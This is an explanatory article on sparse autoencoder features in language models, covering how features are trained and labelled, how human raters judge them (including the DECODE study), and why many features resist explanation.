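# The limits of sparse autoencoder features: unexplained features, labelling costs and causal role

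## What a sparse autoencoder feature is and how it gets a label

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train to break the internal activity of a larger network, usually a language model, into parts that people can understand, called features. Each feature has a direction in the model's activity and a strength at each point in a text. A person or another language model gives it a short description, or label, such as "legal language". *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) and *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to small language models. It then became popular in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out how neural networks compute their outputs.

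### Tokens, neurons and superposition

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers, which update it using the surrounding text. The list at a given layer is the token's activation vector at that layer. In Qwen3-8B, one of the open models that *Qwen-Scope* (2026) covers, this vector has 4,096 numbers.

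A neuron is a single number in a model's activation vector. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret even though they are the obvious unit to inspect. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic. In the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied, one neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

One explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) sets out at length. A space of 4,096 dimensions can hold only 4,096 directions at exact right angles to one another, but it can hold many more that are almost at right angles. A network could give each concept its own direction, spread over many neurons, and so represent more concepts than it has neurons. The concepts would then interfere with one another, because activity along one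 direction looks like faint activity along others. This interference is low if most concepts are absent most of the time, as legal language is absent from most text, because few concepts are then active at the same time.

Elhage and colleagues showed the effect by training a tiny network to represent five input variables in two dimensions. When the inputs were usually non-zero, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When the inputs were usually zero, it stored additional ones in directions that were no longer at right angles. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how far this carries over to real networks, and researchers still dispute the point. Superposition is also not the only possible cause of muddled neurons. Bricken and colleagues trained networks in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and the neurons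 were still not cleanly interpretable.

### The autoencoder

An SAE is an attempt to undo the packing. It takes the activation vector x of one token, computes from it a much longer list f of feature strengths, and then rebuilds x from f as well as it can:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The top line is the encoder. For each feature, it multiplies the numbers in x by a set of learned weights (one row of the matrix W_enc), adds them up and adds a constant from b_enc. ReLU then replaces any negative result with zero, so a feature is either off or on with some positive strength. The bottom line is the decoder. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction, a list of numbers as long as x. The reconstruction x̂ is a constant vector b_dec plus each active feature's direction multiplied by its strength.

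Training adjusts the weights to make this loss small over billions of tokens:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_M)

The training loss is the reconstruction error, which is the squared distance between x and x̂, plus a sparsity penalty, which is the sum of all M feature strengths times a constant λ that the researcher picks. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains that a high λ leaves fewer features active but loses information, while a low λ gives a better copy that is harder to read. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that without the penalty, the SAE could copy x perfectly by assigning one feature to each existing dimension and leaving all its other features at zero, which would not explain anything about x.

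Newer SAEs enforce sparsity differently. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, keep only the k strongest features on each token and set the rest to zero, a design called TopK. The JumpReLU design, which Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, used for Google's Gemma 2 models, gives each feature its own threshold and penalises the number of active features instead of their total strength. (They call the units "latents" and keep the word "feature" for the concepts that the language model itself is supposed to represent.)

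The standard loss doesn't measure whether a feature means anything to a person or whether the language model uses it. Researchers usually hope that a dictionary which reconstructs activity with few features at a time will happen to find the units that matter. A few of the SAEs in *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) are partial exceptions, because their training ended with a short phase that also penalised changes to the language model's predictions.

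### A worked example

In a small hypothetical example, an activation vector has two numbers and the dictionary has three features, whose directions point 120 degrees apart. Someone has labelled the features "legal language", "French" and "cooking". For simplicity, the encoder weights equal the directions, every encoder constant is −0.2, and the decoder constant is zero. One token has the activation vector x = (2, 0.3).

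| Feature | Direction | Encoder result before ReLU | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal language | (1, 0) | 2.00 − 0.2 = 1.80 | 1.80 |
| French | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.74 − 0.2 = −0.94 | 0 |
| Cooking | (−0.5, −0.87) | −1.26 − 0.2 = −1.46 | 0 |

Only the "legal language" feature is active, so x̂ is 1.8 × (1, 0) = (1.8, 0). This differs from x by (0.2, 0.3), a squared error of 0.13. With λ = 0.1, the sparsity penalty is 0.1 × 1.8 = 0.18, so the total loss is 0.31.

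Now suppose the token comes from a French contract, and the model has added the legal and French directions at strength 1 each, giving x = (0.5, 0.87). The encoder activates the right two features, but only at about 0.3 each, because the two directions partly cancel. This effect, called interference, is severe here because the space has only two dimensions. With thousands of dimensions, directions can be much closer to right angles, so they interfere less.

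### Dictionary sizes and what the reconstruction leaves out

Real dictionaries have far more than three features. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) report in *DECODE* that dictionaries typically have 16,384 to 262,144 features, of which usually less than 1% are active on any input. *Qwen-Scope* has a separate dictionary for every layer of seven models, each with about 32,000 to 128,000 features. The largest dictionary from Lieberum and colleagues has about a million features, and their main release contains more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million features in total, though many probably overlap.

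The largest single dictionaries were trained on company models. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained one with 16 million features on GPT-4. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. These totals can overstate how many features are live. About 65% of the features in the 34-million dictionary never fired over a sample of 10 million tokens, which leaves roughly 12 million that did.

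These dictionaries do not capture all of a model's activity. In the Claude dictionaries, fewer than 300 features were active per token on average, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the model's activity, so up to 35% could be missing. Gao and colleagues measured the loss by replacing GPT-4's activations at one layer with the reconstruction and running the rest of the model on it. Its predictions were then only as good as those of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power.

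The missing part, x − x̂, appears to be more than noise. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels and Smith (2024) could predict about half of it, and over 90% of its length, with a linear function of the original activation. No feature represents what it contains, so it gets no label. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) points out that editing the features cannot change it either, which limits what any study of features can establish about the model.

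### How a feature gets its label

Training produces numbered features without names. A person can name a feature by reading the text that activates it. In examples from Kim and colleagues, a reader would label a feature active on "integral", "derivative" and "algebra" as mathematics, and one active on "freind", "adress" and "recieve" as typos. Reading takes time, so studies that rely on it usually stop at around a hundred features. To label whole dictionaries of features, researchers use language models, following a method that OpenAI researchers first used in 2023 on the neurons of GPT-2. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) describes a version of this method in four steps.

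To label features, researchers first run the model and its SAE over a large body of text and record how strongly each feature fires on each token. Paulo and colleagues used 10 million tokens. The choice of text matters because researchers can't label a feature from text on which it never fires. In a dictionary of 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B, 15% did not fire on their sample, compared with 1% on a different collection that was closer to the SAE's training data.

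Next they pick activating examples for each feature, which are passages of text where the feature's strength is above zero. Here they used 40 passages of 32 tokens each. Passages this short suit most features but will miss a pattern that only appears over a page. The label can only describe what the passages contain, so it also depends on whether the passages are drawn from the feature's whole range of strengths or only from its strongest activations.

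The third step is writing the label. An explainer, here the language model Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, is given the passages with the active tokens marked and their strengths listed, and writes a short description of what they share. One feature fired on phrases such as "will return to", "circle back" and "were forced to retreat". Its label began "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change" and also mentioned returns and reversals.

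The last step is to test the label. A scorer, again a language model, receives the label and other passages, and has to identify which passages activate the feature. Its performance determines the feature's interpretability score, although there are several ways to compute such a score and they measure different things. A label can look sensible and still score badly. Cunningham and colleagues list a feature that GPT-4 described as "legal terms and court case references", which scored 0.19. A score of 1 would mean that activations predicted from the label correlated perfectly with the real ones, and 0 would mean that the two had no linear relation.

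### Three claims in one label

Someone who reads "legal language" next to a feature could take it to mean any of three things:

- Specificity: when the feature fires, the text is legal.
- Sensitivity: when the text is legal, the feature fires.
- Use: the model relies on the feature, so that changing its strength changes what the model writes in a way that fits the label.

Each of these claims needs separate evidence. A set of activating examples is evidence only of specificity, because it contains no legal passages on which the feature did not activate. A feature could also pass both tests on text without the model using it for anything. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that because an SAE learns from activations, its features could in theory reflect structure in the training text that has no bearing on how the network works.

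The researchers tested separately whether their feature for Arabic script fired only on that script, whether it fired on all of it, and whether the model used the feature. The results were uneven even for this hand-picked case. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature fired. That share rose from 25% where the feature was barely active to 98% where it was strongly active. The feature was less consistent at detecting all Arabic script. It missed the common prefix "al-" in five sampled examples, and a different Arabic feature fired in exactly those places. When the researchers set the feature to zero while the model ran (an ablation), the model got worse at predicting Arabic text.

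Specificity and sensitivity can fail independently. Gao and colleagues describe a unit from the earlier OpenAI work that fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", yet a label covering every "stop" earned a high score. That label fits everything the unit fires on, but it also covers uses of "stop" where the unit doesn't fire. They also found the reverse problem in a feature that fired on 97% of the text matching its automatically built description. The description covered only 56% of the places where the feature fired.

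Casual wording most easily implies sensitivity, the claim that a feature activates whenever its concept is present. On its *Gemma Scope* page for the public, Google DeepMind says that a feature "lights up whenever the AI recognizes a specific concept". Templeton and colleagues were more careful about Claude's features. They tested specificity and use, and wrote that they had more trouble measuring sensitivity, partly because it is hard to gather text about a concept without bias.

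"Scaling Monosemanticity" tests separately what a code-error feature responds to and whether it affects the model's behaviour. The feature fired on a misspelled variable name in Python and on similar bugs in C and Scheme, but not on typos in English prose. The paper treats this as evidence only that the feature responds to bugs. It tests the effect on behaviour by steering, which means raising or lowering a feature's strength while the model runs. Forcing the feature high on correct code made the model invent an error message. When the feature was forced low on faulty code, the model predicted the output that the code would have given without the bug.

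Steering of this kind has since become the usual check on a label. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, describe the standard protocol as writing a label from the examples that activate a feature most strongly, then steering that one feature at one typical strength. Most features in a large dictionary are labelled only from the text that activates them, but some are easier to describe by their effect on the model's output. For example, Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model write words related to reputation, although the text that activates it has no simple description.

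## How people rate features, and how many they cannot explain

A language model writes most of the labels in a large dictionary, but researchers still rely on people to judge whether a feature makes sense. Bricken and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they had no metric they trusted more than human judgement. The value of a human rating depends on what the rater sees, what question they answer and who they are, and studies differ widely on all three.

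The rater typically sees a page about one feature, with passages of text in which darker highlighting marks the tokens where the feature fired more strongly. The page may also list the feature's effects on the model's logits, the raw scores the model gives to possible next tokens. The rater guesses what the feature responds to, checks the guess against the passages and gives a verdict. In a blinded study, the rater doesn't know whether the page describes an SAE feature or an ordinary neuron, or which SAE the feature came from.

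Ratings can depend on which passages the rater sees. Many polysemantic neurons seem to respond to a single concept if the rater sees only the passages that activate them most strongly. Bricken and colleagues saw this weakness in their own earlier work, so they divided each feature's range of activation strengths into 11 equal bands, drew passages from all of them, and had the rater score each band separately.

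### Ratings from 2023 and 2024

Adam Jermyn, one of that study's authors, did all the scoring. Jermyn formed an interpretation of each feature or neuron and then added up points for five judgements.

| Judgement | Points |
|---|---|
| Confidence in the interpretation | 0–3 |
| How well the strongly activating tokens fit it | 0–5 |
| How well the tokens that the feature makes more likely fit it | 0–3 |
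| If some of those likelier tokens don't fit, whether their effect sizes are clearly separate from the rest | 0–1 |
| How specific the interpretation is | 0–3 |

The maximum score is 14, not 15, because the one-point item applies only when some of the likelier tokens don't fit. Jermyn scored 412 bands from 162 features and neurons. The median score was 12 for feature bands and 0 for neuron bands, where 0 means Jermyn could not form a hypothesis. The researchers counted scores above 8 as "quite interpretable", a cutoff they said they drew "very subjectively".

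One person's taste is unlikely to explain a gap of 12 points, so the comparison with neurons is fairly convincing. The study is much weaker evidence of what share of features make sense. Its only rater was an author of the paper. A feature could also score 11 without any sensible effect on the model's output, by getting 3 points for confidence, 5 for fit with the text and 3 for specificity. The researchers had also already excluded 460 of the dictionary's 4,096 features (11%). Of these, 168 never fired and 292 fired on less than one example in a million, and in the researchers' experience almost none of the very rare ones were interpretable.

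The features that Templeton and colleagues studied in Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024 were harder to rate, because many are more abstract than a script or a file format. They wrote a rubric for specificity alone, with scores from 0 to 3. A score of 0 means the label is irrelevant to the whole passage, and a 1 means it is only vaguely related or fits a distant part of the passage. A 2 means it is loosely related to the highlighted text or fits something close by, and a 3 means it cleanly identifies the highlighted text.

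Claude 3 Opus, another Anthropic model, rated about 1,000 activations per feature in this way, and the researchers checked some of its answers by hand. Strong activations scored high and weak ones lower. The researchers had chosen the four features shown because they were straightforward, so these scores don't indicate how a typical feature would rate. They also inspected 50 random features and 50 random neurons by hand and reported that the neurons seemed significantly less interpretable, but gave no scores.

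Elsewhere in the paper, Templeton and colleagues checked which concepts had their own feature. A human rater read machine-written labels and decided whether each one singled out the concept. For the physicist Richard Feynman, a label about mid-20th century physicists "such as" Feynman would fail, but the same label with "especially" instead of "such as" would just pass. The researchers said most cases were much clearer, but a stricter or looser rater would have counted a different number of concepts.

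In 2024, other researchers asked raters a simpler question to compare a new design, the Gated SAE, with the standard one. Raters saw features in random order and answered Yes, No or Maybe to whether there was an explanation for each one's behaviour, particularly on its strongest examples. Five raters covered 150 features from the language model Pythia-2.8B, and seven covered 192 from Gemma-7B. With No scored as 0, Maybe as 1 and Yes as 2, Gated features averaged 0.13 higher than standard ones (90% confidence interval 0 to 0.26). The researchers concluded that Gated features were at least comparable to standard ones, but that the study could not show they were better.

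They also found weak statistical evidence that the raters differed from one another, and took this as a reminder that the judgments were partly subjective. Each feature had only one rater, so nobody could check whether two people would give the same feature the same answer.

*Jumping Ahead* (2024), the paper that introduced the JumpReLU design, describes a similar exercise with five raters and features from 81 SAEs. The raters saw examples from the full range of activation strengths and judged whether each feature was "mostly monosemantic", meaning that it responds mainly to one thing. The shares of Yes, Maybe and No answers were about the same for JumpReLU, TopK and Gated SAEs. According to Lieberum and colleagues, each SAE had 131,000 features, and the SAEs were trained on activations from layers 9, 20 and 31 of Gemma 2 9B.

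In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), crowdworkers described neurons and features and rated the interpretability of each from 0 to 100. Random neurons averaged 32.6 and random features 52.8. Features that the researchers had already linked to the model's performance on a task averaged 62.3 for one task and 81.5 for another. The researchers say their selection of annotators "certainly influenced" the results, and that a random sample of people would probably have varied more.

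All of these studies were better at comparing sets of features than at counting the features nobody can explain. A generous rater will be generous to both sides of a blinded comparison, so the difference between them can remain. But the share of features judged unexplainable depends directly on how strict the rater is.

### Sorting a whole dictionary

Kim and colleagues tried to sort every feature in one dictionary, including the failures. They took 16,384 features from layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B and recruited three researchers with between one and three years of experience in interpretability. The researchers worked in DECODE, a visual tool that displays a feature's activating examples, the labels that three different language models wrote for it, the phrases on which those labels agree, and the labels' interpretability scores. Each feature came with 20 activating examples, spread evenly over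 four bands of strength. The experts sorted features into five categories:

- Well-Explained: the labels capture the pattern that the activating examples share.
- Noisy Activation: the examples have no coherent pattern.
- Missed Syntax: the examples share a surface pattern, such as a prefix, that the labels leave out.
- Missed Context: the examples share a topic, domain or tone that the labels leave out.
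- Incoherent Splitting: two features divide one concept at an arbitrary boundary, as when one fires on "state" and the other on different words that begin with "sta".

Each expert worked in three stages. The expert first looked at pairs of similar features and set aside any that split a concept arbitrarily, then judged whether the labels of the remaining features fitted the examples. In the last stage, the expert decided what had gone wrong with the features that failed, and could still change the verdict to Well-Explained. At each stage the expert judged a few dozen cases by hand, and a classifier trained on those verdicts sorted the rest. The table gives each expert's final count, with the number judged by hand in parentheses.

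| Category | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-Explained | 8,403 (41) | 7,567 (40) | 7,319 (61) |
| Noisy Activation | 7,123 (16) | 7,369 (20) | 7,613 (25) |
| Missed Syntax | 70 (3) | 1,187 (6) | 820 (4) |
| Missed Context | 731 (2) | 243 (3) | 590 (2) |
| Incoherent Splitting | 57 (26) | 18 (16) | 42 (14) |
| Total | 16,384 (88) | 16,384 (85) | 16,384 (106) |

Well-Explained features made up 45% to 51% of the dictionary, and Noisy Activation features 43% to 46%. Taken at face value, these figures mean that the experts could find no pattern in nearly half of the features. Kim and colleagues conclude that most failures come from the SAE, not the models that write the labels, and that better prompts for those models would therefore leave most of the problem unsolved.

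The numbers in parentheses are a reason for caution. Together, the three experts gave final verdicts by hand on 233 different features, or 1.4% of the dictionary. Expert 1's count of 7,123 noisy features is based on 16 such verdicts. Counts for the rarer categories are even less reliable. Under Missed Syntax, Expert 1 ended with 70 features from three hand verdicts, and Expert 2 with 1,187 from six.

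The 233 were not a random sample either. DECODE first shows the expert typical examples from different parts of the dictionary, then the cases that are hardest for its classifier, and then cases on which several classifiers disagree. This is a sensible way to train a classifier with few verdicts, but it makes the sample a poor basis for estimating a proportion. Noisy Activation made up only 18% to 24% of the hand verdicts. That isn't a fair estimate either, because a feature that failed the second stage got a final verdict by hand only if the expert also judged it in the third.

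One of the tool's settings may also have pushed the totals towards an even split. Features whose labels had a low average interpretability score were counted as failures without an expert's check. The default cut-off of 0.35 roughly balanced the two groups, though experts could change it. If a study starts with a nearly even split and ends with one, the result only partly reflects the features themselves.

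### How accurate the categories were

To check the categories, Kim and colleagues built a reference set from the 233 features. One author and the language model Claude Opus 4.8 labelled the features independently, without seeing the experts' verdicts. The author then read the model's reasons before choosing the final labels. The researchers say these labels are one author's reading of the categories and not the truth.

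They measured agreement with the reference by macro-F1, which stops common categories from hiding failures on rare ones. Suppose that a reference set has ten features, eight well explained and two noisy, and a careless rater calls all ten well explained. The rater is right 80% of the time. F1 is calculated for one category at a time from precision (the share of the rater's picks that are right) and recall (the share of the true cases that the rater finds):

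F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For "well explained", precision is 0.8 and recall is 1, so F1 is 0.89. For "noisy", F1 is 0 because the rater found none of the noisy features. Macro-F1, the average of the two, is 0.44, which describes this rater much better than the 80% accuracy does.

| Source of the categories | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Fixed rule using automated scores only | 0.36 |
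| One expert, hand verdicts only | 0.60–0.65 |
| One expert, classifier's verdicts only | 0.23–0.29 |
| One expert, both together | 0.37–0.41 |
| Two experts combined | 0.50–0.54 |
| Three experts combined | 0.62 |

The experts' verdicts were decent and the classifier's were poor, yet the classifier supplied over 99% of the totals for the dictionary. Kim and colleagues point out that the reference set contains unusually difficult features, so the classifier may do better on ordinary ones, though how much better is unknown. At least one expert had judged every feature in the reference set by hand, so the score of 0.62 for three experts measures human verdicts on those 233 features and doesn't show how well the classifier did on the other 16,151.

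The fixed rule in the top row sorted features by DECODE's default cut-offs on similarity and interpretability scores, without anyone inspecting them. Its overall result was close to a single expert's, but it made the opposite mistakes. It put 58% of the noisy features under Well-Explained and correctly identified only 10% of them, while the experts' sessions identified 67% to 87%. The rule did better on well-explained features, identifying 84% of them, against 55% to 75% for the experts.

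In each session, the expert failed to recognise between a quarter and nearly half of the well-explained features, measured against the reference set. These mistakes are the safer kind for compiling a list of trustworthy features, but they are a problem for estimating how many features cannot be explained. If experts missed a similar share across the dictionary, the true share of noisy features could be well below 43%.

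### What "subjective" means here

Researchers often call these ratings subjective, which could mean several things. Raters may be inconsistent, so the same person might answer differently on another day. They may see the same pattern but disagree about how clean it must be to pass. Or there may be no fact about what a feature represents. More raters per feature would average out inconsistency, and shared standards would reduce differences in strictness, but neither would help in the third case.

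The usual measure of agreement between two raters is Cohen's kappa. It compares how often they agree with how often they would agree by chance, given how freely each one uses each category. In this invented example, two raters judge the same 100 features:

| | B: well explained | B: noisy |
|---|---|---|
| A: well explained | 40 | 20 |
| A: noisy | 5 | 35 |

They agree on 75 features. Rater A calls 60% well explained and rater B 45%, so by chance they would agree on 0.60 × 0.45 + 0.40 × 0.55 = 49% of them. Kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that they achieve:

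κ = (0.75 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49) = 0.51

A kappa of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 would mean agreement no better than chance. B rejects a feature that A accepts in 20 cases, and the reverse happens in only five, so B is stricter. If the 25 disagreements had split 13 to 12, kappa would have been almost the same, but inconsistency would be the more likely explanation.

Kim and colleagues report kappas from 0.48 to 0.66 between pairs of experts. They found that the disagreements were systematic and that the experts differed mainly in how strictly they drew the line between Well-Explained and Noisy Activation. This favours the second meaning, though the evidence is thin. More than one expert gave a final hand verdict on only 33 features, so each pair probably had about 20 in common, and a kappa from 20 features can easily be off by 0.3. The experts' totals for Noisy Activation also lie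 within three percentage points of each other, closer than large differences in strictness would suggest. But this is a weak objection, because the totals were derived from the verdicts through a classifier.

One person's ratings also showed some signs of inconsistency. Expert 2 read the phrases on which the machine labels agreed before reading the activating examples, and later reversed three verdicts. For one feature the phrase was "missing". Expert 2 looked for that idea in the examples, found few matches and failed the feature. On a second look, Expert 2 found the pattern in wordings such as "citation omitted" and changed the rating to Well-Explained. Kim and colleagues call this anchoring, and recommend that tools show the examples first. The other two experts read the examples first and did not show the problem.

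Three reversals by one person can't establish that the order was to blame. The workflow could also reveal only wrongful rejections, because its last stage rechecked the features an expert had rejected but not those that had passed. If a plausible machine label had led Expert 2 to accept a muddled feature, the procedure would not have caught the mistake.

Some results from outside SAE research that seem to show evaluators applying different standards need careful reading. In *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), nine evaluators scored explanations of two other kinds of neural network on qualities such as usefulness and correctness. For one network, kappa averaged −0.02, slightly worse than chance, yet pairs of scores were within one point of each other 78% of the time. The paper attributes the low kappa to evaluators with different expertise using the scale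 differently, rather than to random disagreement, but these figures are consistent with either explanation. Evaluators who picked at random among three neighbouring scores would match exactly 33% of the time and be within one point 78% of the time. The evaluators in the study matched exactly 32% of the time.

A task with right answers is a better test than ratings of whether people can recognise a pattern in what activates a feature. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) describes one called intruder detection, in which a person sees passages that activate a feature along with one that doesn't, and has to pick the odd one out. The SAE's activations determine the right answer, so it doesn't depend on the rater's standards. Human accuracy averaged 65% over 56 features, and 78% when the passages came from the strongest activations. Accuracy fell for weaker activations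 but stayed above chance.

So people do detect real regularities in many features, and it is wrong to claim that there is never any fact to agree on. There may still be none for some features, since people could average 65% while doing little better than guessing on many features. The task also doesn't require anyone to put the pattern into words, so two people could spot the same intruder but disagree about what the other passages have in common.

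Agreement may also depend on what the raters have to decide. In *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), two SAE researchers independently rated descriptions of 40 features. Each description connected the text that activates a feature with the words that the feature promotes. For example, a feature might fire on "cat" and make "cute" more likely. One researcher's pass or fail judgments matched an automated score on 38 features (95%) and the other's on 37 (92.5%), so the two disagreed with each other on at most five. The experts in DECODE also had to give a reason for each failure, which may be harder to agree on than whether a label passes. All three found it hardest to say why a label had failed, and their totals differed most for Missed Syntax and Missed Context.

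Kim and colleagues suggest a shared codebook with example features for each category, and a second opinion only on borderline cases. If the experts differ mainly in strictness, the codebook should make their ratings more consistent. The same experts could test this directly by rating a random sample of features before and after agreeing on a codebook. This would also give the first sound estimate of how many features in this dictionary they cannot explain.

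## Why some features resist explanation

The experts who used DECODE called a feature noisy when they could find no pattern in its 20 activating examples. Kim and colleagues attribute all of these failures to the SAE, but there are other possible explanations. The reader may have seen too little text. The feature could also be an intermediate step in a computation, a pattern in the data that the model doesn't use, or a concept that people have no word for. Kim and colleagues partly allow for this, noting that features with several meanings, and output features, may deserve a category separate from noise.

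### The SAE learned a poor feature

SAE training rewards accurate reconstruction, but an SAE can reconstruct an activation vector perfectly while getting the concepts behind it wrong. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, give an example in which a model represents three concepts in two dimensions. The first concept has a dimension to itself, and the other two point in opposite directions along the second dimension. On one token the concepts have strengths 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, so the activation vector is (0.5, 1.0 − 0.8) = (0.5, 0.2). An SAE that is optimal for this arrangement finds strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0. These reconstruct the vector exactly, but they understate the second concept and miss the third.

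Cui and colleagues prove that an SAE does not generally recover the true concepts, but that it does if these are so rare that two almost never occur together. Their analysis leaves out the sparsity penalty and the constant terms, so it identifies a way SAEs can fail but doesn't measure how often they do. It also explains missing activations better than meaningless ones. A feature that doesn't fire when an opposing concept is present will miss some text it should fire on, but the text on which it does fire should still make sense.

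Some features may also be hard to explain because they are accidents of one training run. An SAE starts from random weights, so its features can differ from one run to the next. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) compares stable features, which reappear across runs, with unstable ones, which don't. The labels of stable features were better at predicting where the features fire, and the share with a perfect score was about 4.5 times as large. Labels of unstable features often described letter patterns, capitals or punctuation, while those of stable features more often described how words function in context. An unstable feature could still be meaningful, though, because two SAEs can divide the same part of the activation space in different ways.

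Interference from other features can make an interpretable feature fire weakly on unrelated text, and these weak activations can make it look uninterpretable. The DECODE experts saw 20 examples for each feature, five of them from the weakest quarter of its activations. Those five could hide a pattern that is clear in the other 15.

Most features rarely fire, but some fire on between 10% and 50% of tokens, and their activating examples can look like arbitrary text. These dense features have also looked like failures of training, and some researchers have added penalties to the training loss to remove them. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested whether training creates them. They took an SAE for layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B and removed the directions spanned by its dense features from the model's activations. A new SAE trained on what remained learned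 almost no dense features. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of ordinary features, an SAE trained on the result did learn dense features. Dense features therefore reflect something in the model's activations.

Many dense features come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. A feature's strength can't be negative, so an SAE needs two features to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative, and someone who inspects only one of them sees half of that quantity. Some dense features have recognisable functions. In early layers, several track how far a token is from the start of its sentence or paragraph, which is relevant to nearly every prediction. At layer 25, a fifth of the dense features raise or lower the scores of next tokens that begin with a particular letter. However, Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of the dense features, and they suspect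 that some of the others are noisy mixtures of sparser ones.

### The reader saw too little text

When a feature rarely fires, there is little text from which to explain it. In the 131,000-feature dictionary for Gemma 2 9B, Paulo and colleagues found that, on average, 30% of the features in a layer fired at most 200 times over 10 million tokens. That is about 39,000 features per layer, and roughly half of those never fired.

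Most of the silent features were working, but the sample lacked the text that activates them. When the researchers lengthened the passages from 256 tokens to 1,024, the length used to train the SAE, the share of features that never fired fell from 15% to 5%. Text closer to the SAE's training data reduced that share further and halved the share that fired 200 times or fewer, to 15%. Dictionary size also matters. In a smaller dictionary of 16,000 features for the same model, only about 10% fired this rarely on the original sample. Paulo and colleagues take this as a sign that the larger SAE learned more features specific to its training data.

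A feature that fires often can still be hard to explain if its pattern is longer than the passages shown to the explainer. For example, a feature that fires near the start of every paragraph could look random in 32-token passages, because many of them would not include the paragraph break. With longer passages, Paulo and colleagues would have had to show the explainer fewer examples or pay for a more powerful explainer, so they left such features to later work.

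Readers also can't test a guess about a feature when they have only fixed examples. One of the DECODE experts wanted to type in new text and see whether the feature fired.

### The feature is a step in a computation

Labelling a feature from its activating examples assumes that the feature stands for something in the text. Lewis Smith, a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team writing in a personal capacity, challenged this assumption in *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024). The hypothesis holds that everything a network computes can be described by directions in its activity, each with a single meaning that people can understand. A large enough catalogue of features would then fully describe the model. Smith accepts that networks represent many things as directions, but argues that a direction can have an exact role in the network without having a clear meaning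 in terms of its input or output.

Smith's example is the counter in a program loop. A program that repeats an operation ten times has to track how many repetitions it has done. The counter is simple and essential, but its value may not correspond to anything in the program's input or output. Someone who saw only the input and output would struggle to explain why the counter stood at 4, even though the reason is easy to see in the code.

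Even an SAE that recovered a model's features perfectly could turn up some that make little sense alone. In a one-layer model, each unit of a feature's strength adds a roughly fixed amount to the logit of every possible next token. For the words "pleasant" and "unpleasant", this means that

log(P(pleasant) / P(unpleasant)) = a·d + c

Here a is the feature's strength, d is the difference between the amounts that one unit of strength adds to the two logits, and c covers everything else in the model. As a rises, the ratio either always increases or always decreases.

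Now suppose the model reads weather reports and has to complete "The day was". The word "pleasant" is likely at 20 °C and unlikely at 0 °C or 40 °C. A single feature whose strength rises with temperature can't produce this pattern, but two features can. In this invented case, c is −2, and d is 2 for feature A and −4 for feature B.

| Temperature | Strength of A | Strength of B | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
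| 0 °C | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| 10 °C | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 °C | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 30 °C | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 40 °C | 4 | 2 | −2 |

Feature A is hard to understand without feature B. A fires most strongly on the hottest days and pushes the model towards "pleasant", although the model predicts "unpleasant" for those days. The model needs more features to fit a more complicated relationship, and each one then means less by itself. In deeper models, later layers can transform the relationship nonlinearly, so a single feature is less constrained. Such features are therefore possible, but we can't tell from this argument how common they are.

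Real models contain something like Smith's counter. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width. They found ten features that each fire over a range of character counts since the last break, with overlapping ranges such as 35 to 55 and 45 to 65. The model combines this count with the line width to estimate how much room is left, then compares that with the length of the next word. The researchers could change whether the model broke the line by replacing the activity for the true count with the average activity for a different count.

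These features track how many characters into a line the text is. No word corresponds to being 50 characters in, so a list of highlighted tokens is a poor way to discover what the features do. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) reports similar features in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. The researchers wrapped 1,000 documents into lines of 150 characters and plotted each feature's average strength against position in the line. One Llama feature peaked at about the 62nd character. The automatic labels often sounded plausible but didn't identify the counting. In both studies, people could explain the features only after they suspected counting and measured the right quantity.

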